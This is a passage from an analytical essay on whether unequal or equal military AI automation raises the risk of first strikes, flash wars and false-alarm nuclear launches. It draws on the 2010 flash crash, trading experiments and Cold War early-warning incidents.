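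This argument is about a lead in research and manufacturing rather than a gap in automation. A state could use AI to design cheap satellites and interceptors but leave every decision about warning and launch to people. Its rival would still have reason to fear a first strike, and could not remove that danger by speeding up its own decisions.

Horowitz doubts that AI will make mobile launchers and submarines easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track all of a country's mobile launchers at once across a large territory, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. A launcher driving at 40 km/h would travel almost 7 km during a 10-minute missile flight. The defender would presumably also try to hide its launchers.

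Submarines are even harder to track. Pimpale describes radar satellites that could detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, and laser satellites that could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Both would give only temporary positions, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines continuously. Horowitz doubts that drones could do this. They would need to be quiet and operate for long periods, but they are small, have limited power and cannot communicate easily under water. Even tracking British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

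The attacker also needs near-perfect results. If a defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%. Missile defences might stop some of the missiles from the surviving submarines, but the attacker would have to trust a system it had never used against a real nuclear attack. Pimpale's argument is a reason to watch tracking and missile-defence programmes closely, but it does not establish that a disarming strike against a large nuclear power will become practical.

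Fear of a disarming strike could still make a crisis more dangerous. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear and AI specialists. One group of participants concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed because it thought the defender could deceive the software with misleading data. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only needs to seem capable to be destabilising. In the threshold model, an unreliable system doesn't raise F for an attacker that knows it is unreliable, but it lowers S, and therefore the threshold, for a defender that believes it works.

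### How might the slower side compensate?

If the slower side can launch on warning, before its silos are hit, the faster side gains less by attacking. In the example, this might return the faster side's F from −50 to −80 and its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80. Pre-delegation can also reduce the gain from attacking by making it less useful to kill the leadership, provided the faster side knows about it. Both policies could therefore make a deliberate attack less likely but an accidental war more likely, since a false alarm or a subordinate's error could lead to a launch. A plan by the slower side to strike early doesn't help deter a deliberate attack, because it gives the faster side good reason to expect one itself.

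Russia may have responded in this way. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow once expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. Russian leaders then began to worry that the United States would learn to find the mobile missiles. Russia invested in a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which would probably have to launch during an attack to be sure of surviving. Geist and Lohn consider this investment close to adopting a policy of launching under attack. The example supports the claim that fear of a rival's technology can change nuclear posture, but Russia's fear concerned tracking, accuracy and missile defence more than the speed of American decisions.

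Leaders' wish to keep control makes the more extreme responses less likely. Horowitz notes that leaders usually avoid limiting their own options in a conflict, and that militaries want full control over their most destructive weapons. Geist and Lohn write that American and Soviet officials "jealously reserved" launch decisions for themselves. Automatic retaliation was also little help in managing a crisis, when leaders need to be able to hold back.

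This is a good reason to doubt that many states will let machines launch nuclear weapons. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they will rely on launch on warning, which can leave the decision with a president. And leaders who feared decapitation have given up some control before, when the United States and the Soviet Union made arrangements to delegate retaliation.

### From fast conventional war to nuclear alert

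A gap in conventional automation could create a nuclear problem for both sides even if neither automates any nuclear function. Horowitz argues that the slower side may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation because it expects AI to make conventional fighting too fast for a reasoned nuclear decision. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberation.

Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Nuclear war plans already assume that conventional fighting has gone badly and that leaders have little time. A state that loses a conventional war quickly may still have all its submarines, so it does not have to fire before it is ready.

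The danger is greater when conventional attacks threaten the nuclear forces themselves. Some states use the same command links for conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to disrupt a conventional campaign could also damage nuclear command. Geist and Lohn add that AI could help precise conventional weapons destroy missile silos. A threat of such an attack would be much more believable than a nuclear threat, and the defender might feel pressure to use its missiles before losing them. The speed of the conventional campaign matters a great deal here because the defender could lose part of its deterrent before deciding whether it was in a nuclear war.

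The risk of nuclear escalation may also make states more reluctant to start a conventional war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model in the journal *International Organization*, finds that this risk can raise or lower how much states must spend on conventional forces to deter each other. The risk of escalation therefore does not always make war more likely overall.

### Do rivals act on each other's fears?

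In the fourth step of the argument, each side foresees how the other will reason. This step depends on the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Ellsberg suggested that such fear matters most when both sides have a low critical risk. If he is right, secure forces also protect against the effect of this fear.

History suggests that states rarely attack because they fear being struck first. In his 1995 article on pre-emptive wars, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. This is strong evidence that crises do not easily turn into pre-emptive wars, but it is weaker evidence about automated forces, because people had hours or days to reconsider in most of the crises that ended peacefully.

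Reiter's count also leaves out preventive wars, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A large AI lead could create that motive. Pimpale expects a lagging state to consider sabotaging its rival's AI programme, and notes that it would have to act before the lead became overwhelming. Physical attacks on data centres would probably start a war, which would be preventive rather than pre-emptive because the lagging state would not be expecting an immediate attack.

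A first-strike advantage can contribute to war even when it is too small to justify pre-emption. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that such an advantage narrows the range of peaceful deals both sides would accept. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each expects to win half of it in a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each would accept any share above 30, so a deal could give either side between 30 and 70. If striking first gains a state an extra 15, each insists on at least 45, and a deal can give either side only between 45 and 55. An even split is still better for both than striking first, but a small misjudgment could now prevent agreement.

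A clear lead might help the two sides reach a deal. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, argues that a state facing a rival with better AI should be more willing to make concessions, which makes war less likely. But this works only if both sides know about the lead. Many uses of military AI depend on speed, secrecy and surprise, and a state that revealed them to impress its rival would help the rival prepare against them. Lindsay concludes that the overall effect of AI on war is indeterminate, because AI can change military power, the costs of war, what states demand and how uncertain they are, all at once.

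### Can inequality make peace easier?

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, compare equal and unequal rivals more directly. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and neither is quite sure how the other sees the situation. Each group has a temptation to attack a peaceful rival and a separate fear of waiting while the rival attacks. To measure the fear, they compare the payoff W, when both sides attack at once, with S, when only the rival attacks. If V is the long-run value of peace and attacking a peaceful rival is worse than peace for both sides, peace can last when:

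(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

The left side of the inequality measures what the two groups would lose by breaking the peace. The right side measures how much each would gain by attacking a rival that was also about to attack. A difference in strength makes the stronger group more tempted to attack, but it can also reduce both groups' fear, because the stronger group has little to lose if it is attacked first and the weaker group can achieve little by attacking.

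Some invented numbers show how this could make peace possible. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each group. If the groups are equal, with F = 6, W = 0 and S = −6, the left side is 4 × 4 = 16 and the right side is 6 × 6 = 36, so peace fails. Now suppose one group is much stronger, with F = 8, W = 7 and S = 6, and the other is much weaker, with F = −8, W = −9 and S = −10. The left side becomes 2 × 18 = 36 and the right side 1 × 1 = 1, so peace can last. The weaker group must still be strong enough to make attacking it worth less than peace to the stronger group, which would attack if its F were above 10.

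Equal build-ups can also be dangerous in the model. If both sides gain the same new weapons, peace becomes harder to sustain when the payoff from being struck first falls by more than the combined fall in the payoffs from striking first and from both sides attacking at once. Automation that makes a surprise attack much more damaging to its victim could have this effect. But Chassang and Padro i Miquel model weapon stocks, and a state with slow decisions may still have a large arsenal, so their result about inequality may not apply to an automation gap.

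A laboratory experiment found that unequal pairs were more dangerous. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired students at an Australian university for 13 rounds of a game. Players earned money each round and could spend some of it on "rockets". A player with more rockets could pay to strike, which wiped out the other player's past earnings and most of their future ones. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both. Striking brought no profit, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of each other had no reason to strike.

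One player struck in 13 of the 29 pairs that started equal (45%) and in 21 of the 30 pairs in which one player started half a rocket ahead (70%). In the pairs that started equal, all 13 strikes came after one player had gained a lead. Nobody struck in the 12 pairs that stayed exactly level by buying a rocket every round.

The experiment is weak evidence that a wide gap prevents attacks. Seven of the nine unequal pairs that stayed peaceful kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, and 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. But nine of those 15 came in the first round, when no other gap was possible. Of the 12 later strikes, only six came at a gap of half a rocket.

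Secrecy also reduced strikes. When players could not see each other's rockets, only 3 of 29 pairs had a strike, because an attacker could not be sure of being ahead. This result differs from Lindsay's expectation that hidden strength leads to miscalculation, though the players had no dispute to bargain over. It suggests that the faster state may be less confident about attacking if it cannot tell how automated its rival is.

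The experiment's results favour equality partly because of its rules. A strike between equal players always ruined both, as if each had a secure second-strike capability. A player who fell behind by even half a rocket could not retaliate at all. Real states with slower decisions may still have submarines that can retaliate, which would make a gap less dangerous than in the game. Two equally fast states might each be able to disarm the other by moving first, which would make equality more dangerous. An experiment on absolute speed would need to let equal players win by striking first.

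## Can two automated forces escalate without anyone deciding to?

In the first-strike argument, a government decides to attack because it fears its rival. Automated forces might also escalate through a chain of small responses that no government chose. Even if each machine followed its instructions correctly, the fight could be out of control before a commander understood it.

Analysts call unintended escalation between automated forces a flash war, by analogy with a flash crash, in which a market collapses and recovers within minutes as trading programs react to one another. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original rules for autonomous weapons, has done much to popularise the idea. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined a front line where thousands of drones on each side respond to one another too quickly for people to intervene. *AI and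 International Stability* (2021), published by CNAS, the think tank where Scharre is vice president, warns that ordinary mistakes of war, such as firing on friendly troops or killing civilians, could grow into a catastrophe before humans had time to act.

The risk of escalation without anyone deciding to escalate is the main reason to think that two highly automated rivals are more dangerous than a pair with only one highly automated side. A chain of very fast replies requires fast machines on both sides. If one side still relies on people, each exchange has to wait for them, and they may decide not to reply at all.

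### A model of the loop

Suppose each side answers a provocation with a response g times as severe, and call g its gain. A side with a gain of 1.2 hits back 20% harder than its rival hit it, and a side with a gain of 0.8 hits back 20% more softly. In one round both sides reply once, so a round multiplies the severity of the incident by the product of the two gains:

severity after n rounds = starting severity × (g₁ × g₂)ⁿ

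If each side has a gain of 1.2, each round multiplies the severity by 1.44. The incident is 8.9 times as severe after six rounds and 12.8 times after seven. Two machines that each reply in one second complete seven rounds in 14 seconds. If people on one side take 30 minutes over each reply, the same seven rounds take about three and a half hours.

| Invented case | Gains | Time for seven rounds | Severity after seven rounds (start = 1) |
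|---|---|---|---|
| Both-automated pair, both escalate | 1.2 and 1.2 | 14 seconds | 12.8 |
| Mixed pair, people also escalate | 1.2 and 1.2 | 3.5 hours | 12.8 |
| Mixed pair, people damp | 1.2 and 0.8 | 3.5 hours | 0.75 |
| Both-human pair, both damp | 0.8 and 0.8 | 7 hours | 0.04 |
| Both-automated pair, both damp | 0.8 and 0.8 | 14 seconds | 0.04 |

The second row shows that slow replies only postpone escalation. The delay still gives leaders three and a half hours to telephone each other and find out whether the first shot was a mistake. But the incident dies out only if people use the time to respond less forcefully. Against a machine with a gain of 1.2, their gain has to be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At 0.8, the incident takes 17 rounds, or more than eight hours, to halve.

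In the last row, two fast machines end the incident sooner than any human could. Speed is therefore dangerous only if the machines tend to escalate. *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, gives a reason to expect escalation. Armed forces will want systems that maximise the chance of winning, and hitting back harder may be the best immediate move for each side even if both end up worse off. A state might also avoid programming mild responses because a rival that discovered them could keep probing at little risk.

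CNAS gives a reason to expect people to have a lower gain than machines. Human soldiers can follow a broad instruction, such as defending a territorial claim without starting a war, and can disregard an order that no longer fits the situation. An autonomous system will follow its rules even when its commander would not want it to. CNAS also judged in 2021 that the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance. The best language models now can, but a weapon that has to react within a second may run much simpler software. Human decisions can also escalate a conflict, because an angry public or a commander who has just lost a crew can push a government's gain well above 1.

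### When the human side cannot damp

A mixed pair loses its advantage if the slower side has pre-delegated authority to fire. That side's forces then reply under standing orders, which determine how strongly and how quickly they respond. The government may still describe its forces as under human control, but in a crisis the pair behaves like one in which both sides are automated.

The advantage also disappears if the automated side keeps acting without waiting for a reply. Suppose its program raises its response by 20% every minute while its sensors show a threat. The incident is more than ten times as severe as it was originally after 13 minutes, and 237 times as severe after 30 minutes, when the human side is ready to answer. Even with a gain of 0.8, the human side's reply would be 190 times as severe as the original provocation.

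The two failures are connected, since a government that expects its rival's machines to act without waiting has a strong reason to pre-delegate. Scharre calls the result an arms race in speed. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if competitors adopted machines that made faster but worse decisions. Competition can lead both governments to automate even if neither wants that outcome.

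### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of this kind of loop comes from the American stock market. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on the crash. It drew partly on an early version of research by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, who examined trading records from more than 15,000 accounts in the market where the crash began. That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades entirely electronically on one exchange. In Eastern time, the crash went as follows:

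1. At 2:32 p.m., on a volatile day when buy orders were already thinning out, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held.
2. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs send orders within milliseconds, bought some of the contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who sold matching shares or funds at the same time and so carried the selling pressure into the stock market.
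4. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Shortly before 2:45 they quickly sold about 2,000, and the price fell further.
5. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange, called Stop Logic, halted trading for five seconds.
6. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Some individual shares kept falling because they had few buyers, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost fully recovered.

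The selling program contained a feedback loop. It sold faster when others traded more, and trading volume rose as fast programs passed contracts back and forth. It sold about 35,000 contracts in roughly 13 minutes. If it kept to its 9% target, the whole market was trading nearly 30,000 contracts a minute, about five times the average over the previous three days. The program used volume as a measure of how much selling the market could absorb, but much of that volume may have been the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

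No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts kept the same relationship between their trading and price changes as on the three days before, while slower market makers changed theirs. Behaviour that was harmless on a normal day did not stop the fall when one seller wanted to sell far more than these traders were willing to hold. These records suggest that high-frequency algorithms played a more limited role than Brown, Gould and Hamilton claim in calling them the primary drivers of the crash. The same concern applies to weapons, because an army can test its own system thoroughly without learning how it will behave against a rival's.

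But the crash is weaker evidence about equal automation than the analogy suggests. People decided to sell and chose the program's settings. High-frequency traders made up about 29% of E-mini volume that day, down from 34%. Brown, Gould and Hamilton write that human investors made the fall worse by selling parts of their portfolios. People and programs were trading in the same market, the people did not slow the feedback loop, and an automatic device stopped it.

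### Are all-machine markets less stable?

Some researchers have tried to compare trading by humans and machines together with trading by machines alone. In the best-known attempt, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the physicist Neil Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and went in one direction for at least ten steps. They found 18,520 such moves, and those lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

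The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a statistical pattern that also fits price changes over longer periods. The pattern did not hold for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A person needs roughly a second to notice a change and act on it. Johnson and colleagues therefore proposed that at this speed the market switches from a mixed phase of humans and machines to an all-machine phase with frequent extreme events.

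In the model, traders choose among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies that respond to the last m price movements. Few traders share a strategy when strategies outnumber traders, so their orders largely cancel out, but when there are more traders than strategies, crowds of them buy or sell together. Very fast programs have little time to process past information, so m is small, there are few strategies, and crowding is likely.

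Their formulas give the size of the effect for 1,000 traders with two strategies each. If the traders respond to the last 13 price movements, there are 16,384 possible strategies, and the typical price swing is about 31 units. If they respond to only the last three, there are 16 possible strategies, and the typical swing is between 144 and 204 units, roughly five to seven times as large.

The danger in this model comes from many traders using the same few simple rules. A state that runs identical software on thousands of drones could have a similar problem, because one misleading signal might trigger them all at once. In the model, adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones can cut the largest swings by about a factor of ten. But the new traders have to act as quickly as the rest, so the model is not evidence that a slow human rival would have the same calming effect.

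Later research casts doubt on the idea of a separate all-machine phase. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 similar events among S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person could have placed such an order, so these events did not need programs reacting to one another. However, the timestamps were accurate only to the second, a serious limitation for events that last milliseconds.

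Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), from the same research group, repeated the analysis with finer timestamps in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They studied 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and another 100 in 2021, by which time algorithms had almost completely replaced human traders. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the largest jumps came with little trading. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a brief shortage of waiting orders as traders cancelled them, and that the mix of humans and machines did not matter.

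This is the most direct market evidence against the claim that all-machine systems are less stable, but it is not conclusive. Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, when a surge of buying squeezed investors who had bet against certain shares. Even without those, the 2021 total is almost twice the 2014 total. The two samples included some different companies and market conditions had changed, so automation may not explain the rise. Like Johnson and colleagues, they had no record of which orders came from people.

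Small crashes in financial markets seldom become large ones. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen mini flash crashes still occur each day in the US stock market, and that they directly affect single shares, not whole markets. If the analogy holds, most clashes between automated forces would also stay local, and the important question would be what lets a few spread.

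Every trader can be a machine in market experiments with language models, and the results of these experiments conflict. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market design in which human players regularly produce bubbles, but the models mostly priced the asset near its true value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), an all-AI market did produce bubbles, and some traders' explanations for their trades described following the trend or riding the bubble. Instructions that suppressed particular biases made the bubbles much smaller. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested a wide range of models and found some that created bubbles without any outside shock.

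The loop gain of an all-machine system depends on which model its owner chooses and how the owner instructs it, which weakens any general claim that two automated forces must escalate. But Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's did, which is the condition for crowding in Johnson's model. Their mixed markets, like those in *Machine Spirits*, combined different models, so they do not show what happens when people on one side face machines on the other.

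### What stops a crash, and what could stop a war?

The five-second pause worked partly because it suspended the loop without closing the market. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but no trade could take place until an auction set a new price. In June 2010 the regulators added a longer pause for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the new circuit breakers halted trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within a five-minute period.

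A pause is most useful when nothing outside the market has changed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators said the five-second halt had worked well on 6 May but might be too short if major news broke. In a military clash, a pause would let both sides discover a software error that had started the fighting, but it would give the attacker time to consolidate after a real attack. Commanders would have trouble telling these two cases apart.

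Markets also have an operator with authority over every trader. Scharre points out that nobody can call a timeout in a war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, who also note the lack of central control, propose a treaty requiring every side's systems to scale back when fighting intensifies too quickly, but they accept that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold.

Two further differences make war look more dangerous than trading. Traders on the E-mini can see the waiting orders at ten price levels in each direction, whereas armed forces hide their positions and their software. Market losses are also easier to reverse. Exchanges cancelled some of the most extreme trades of 6 May later that day, but a missile strike is irreversible. Even in markets, Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of mini flash crashes recovered completely within the next 100 trades.

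A falling price also tends to attract buyers, who can profit if it recovers. Their buying helps slow the fall, even if they have no wish to steady the market. Damage in a war does not reliably slow escalation, because the government that suffers it may either stop fighting or take revenge.

### Why war may be slower than trading

Sceptics reply that the speed of a war depends on weapons as well as decisions. An order to sell shares takes effect almost instantly, but a missile has to fly to its target. Suppose a missile takes ten minutes to fly between two bases, and each side replies only after the other's missile lands. The 14 replies in the model then take two hours and 20 minutes, however fast the computers are, which gives people time to intervene. This protection disappears if each side fires as soon as it detects a launch, because the delay between replies is then only the time needed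 to detect and decide.

The size of the forces also limits escalation. Two patrols with 20 drones each cannot lose more than 40 between them, however strongly each responds to the other. Further escalation requires reinforcements or permission for other weapons to fire, and in most armed forces a person still makes that decision. The loop in the model has no such limit, so it exaggerates what a local clash could do by itself. A state can lower the limit by restricting how many weapons share automatic permission to fire, while connecting weapons in one network raises it.

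These limits are strong for nuclear forces, because a state with secure submarines can wait. They are weaker where weapons are close together or travel at the speed of light, as with lasers and cyberattacks. Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, because it has none of the logistics of physical combat. A flash war is therefore most plausible between nearby drones, ships and air defences, or between computer networks.

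Such escalation may also be some way off. Scharre thinks the shift to machine-speed warfare will take decades, and in 2025 he noted that most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots. Automated air defences have existed since at least the 1980s, but armed forces have rarely used their fully automatic modes in combat. No two automated forces are known to have escalated against each other in the way the model describes, and simulations such as RAND's wargame with human players are no substitute for evidence from a real case.

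A fast clash can make nuclear war more likely even if it does not itself escalate to nuclear use. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command links, automated cyber defences could knock out part of a rival's nuclear warning system within seconds, without either government intending it. The rival's leaders would then have to decide whether the damage was an accident or preparation for a first strike.

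## What do early-warning false alarms show about unequal rivals?

American and Soviet officers have had to decide many times whether a warning of attack was real. In 1960, a US radar in Greenland signaled a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Such false alarms are the best available evidence of how often automated warnings are wrong and how well people catch the errors. But people on both sides still made the launch decision, so applying this evidence to rivals that automate to different degrees requires a model.

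### Four alarms

In the American system, satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. One was in the Pentagon, and another belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to software for testing the computers, which had simulated an attack that somehow reached the live display. It corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the fault.

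Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the checks in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House document. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. A conference of senior officers dismissed the threat in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

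Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, told a more alarming story in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were coming, and then 2,200. He was convinced the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling President Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and Brown's memo does not mention it.

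The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and changed some of the zeros to twos. Podvig's reconstruction for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) gives this sequence, in Eastern time:

1. At 2:25 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200.
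2. At 2:27, SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
3. At 2:28, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing. The crews soon shut down their engines but stayed aboard.
4. At 2:31, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 from submarines.
5. At 2:39, the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command posts. Ten minutes later, the officer raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
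6. At 2:51, the airborne command post of US forces in the Pacific took off.
7. At 2:57, the conference ended.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. Podvig sees no good reason why the officers then took half an hour to end the alarm. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false numbers returned and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first display, but SAC took another 13 minutes to stand down.

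Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985, Congress's audit office, the GAO, told a committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because nobody came close to ordering a launch, but on two days a faulty chip led Strategic Air Command to take the first steps to get its bombers into the air.

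The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983. Computers at the control centre for the Oko warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The crew found no fault in the equipment, but the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. Ground radars could not have confirmed an attack until about 15 minutes after launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and prone to errors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds near a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the sensor.

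On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident* (2022), the rocket's altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II submarine missile. The rocket was in fact a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew did not know. The rocket fell into the sea after 24 minutes.

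President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which Russian leaders confer and authorise nuclear use. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* repeats the story and calls it the only known activation of such a briefcase in response to a possible attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts that the activation happened. No disinterested source with knowledge of the event has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later.

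### Plans for using the weapons matter too

The danger of a false alarm depends partly on how a state plans to respond to it. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig disagrees in a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, although the article he wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000 called the incident "all but disastrous". He explains that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm after Petrov. At worst, the leadership would have issued the preliminary command, which launches nothing, and waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

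Both the United States and the Soviet Union had computers that passed warnings up the chain automatically, but the United States was better prepared to launch on warning, so an alarm could trigger more there. The designers of the Soviet satellites were especially proud that computers made the assessment instead of people. Soviet automation was less dangerous because Soviet plans did not require a quick response.

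Russia's plans may have changed. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and he expects the basic procedure to have stayed the same. If the procedure has changed, an alarm like that of 1983 would be more dangerous now, with or without more automation.

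### How often is an alarm real?

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or roughly 100 a year. Suppose software has to classify 100 such detections a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a real attack. That amounts to one attack in a thousand years. The software recognises 99% of attacks and mistakes 1% of harmless detections for attacks. By Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with how likely the event was beforehand:

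P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

So only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If the software made a hundred times fewer false identifications, still only about 9% of alarms would be real. Requiring a second sensor with the original error rates to agree would raise the share equally, as long as the two sensors fail independently. This is why the American system combined satellites with radars. In 1980, the false numbers reached SAC and the Pentagon only through NORAD's processed feed, so officers could compare them with data directly from the sensors.

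In a severe crisis, each detection might have a 1 in 100 chance of being an attack, and the same alarm from the same software would then have an even chance of being real. An officer who rightly dismisses an alarm in calm times could be wrong to dismiss it in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues report that Petrov, during a very tense period, put the odds that his alarm was real at 50/50. Despite the tension, he thought a surprise attack unlikely. With a machine, someone would have to enter an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm, and a government that already feared its rival might set that figure too high.

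### From one state to a pair

To compare pairs of rivals, suppose that each side has two serious alarms a year. This is close to the American record, since Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in 18 months. Two followed computer faults, one came after radar detected a falling rocket body, and one came after a real Soviet training launch. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a false alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing human checks and a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing automated ones.

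If people check the alarms on both sides, the expected number of false launches is 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004 a year, or one every 2,500 years. If machines check them on both sides, it is 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years. If one side uses people and the other uses machines, it is 0.0022 a year, halfway between the two. In this model, automating one force adds the same risk whether or not the rival has automated too, so the difference between the rivals adds no risk of its own.

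The mixed pair becomes more dangerous than the both-automated pair only if its people filter alarms worse than the machine does. With these figures, they would have to become more than ten times worse than usual, which might happen if a faster rival left them too little time to check.

Suppose an alarm takes three minutes on average to resolve, and the chance that it is still unresolved falls exponentially with time. About 19% of alarms are then unresolved after five minutes, and 3.6% after ten. Losing about seven minutes would leave people with ten times as many unresolved alarms. A rival's faster computers don't shorten a missile's flight, so people are most likely to lose that much time if their own government adopts launch on warning. A government that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as the Soviet Union planned to, loses none of that time.

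Researchers have tried to estimate the risk that false alarms will lead to nuclear war. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) compares how long it takes to resolve false alarms with how long leaders have to decide. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees, diagrams of the failures that must combine to cause a disaster, and accounts for how often crises occur. Any such estimate needs a probability that leaders would launch in response to an alarm they cannot dismiss, and no real case provides one.

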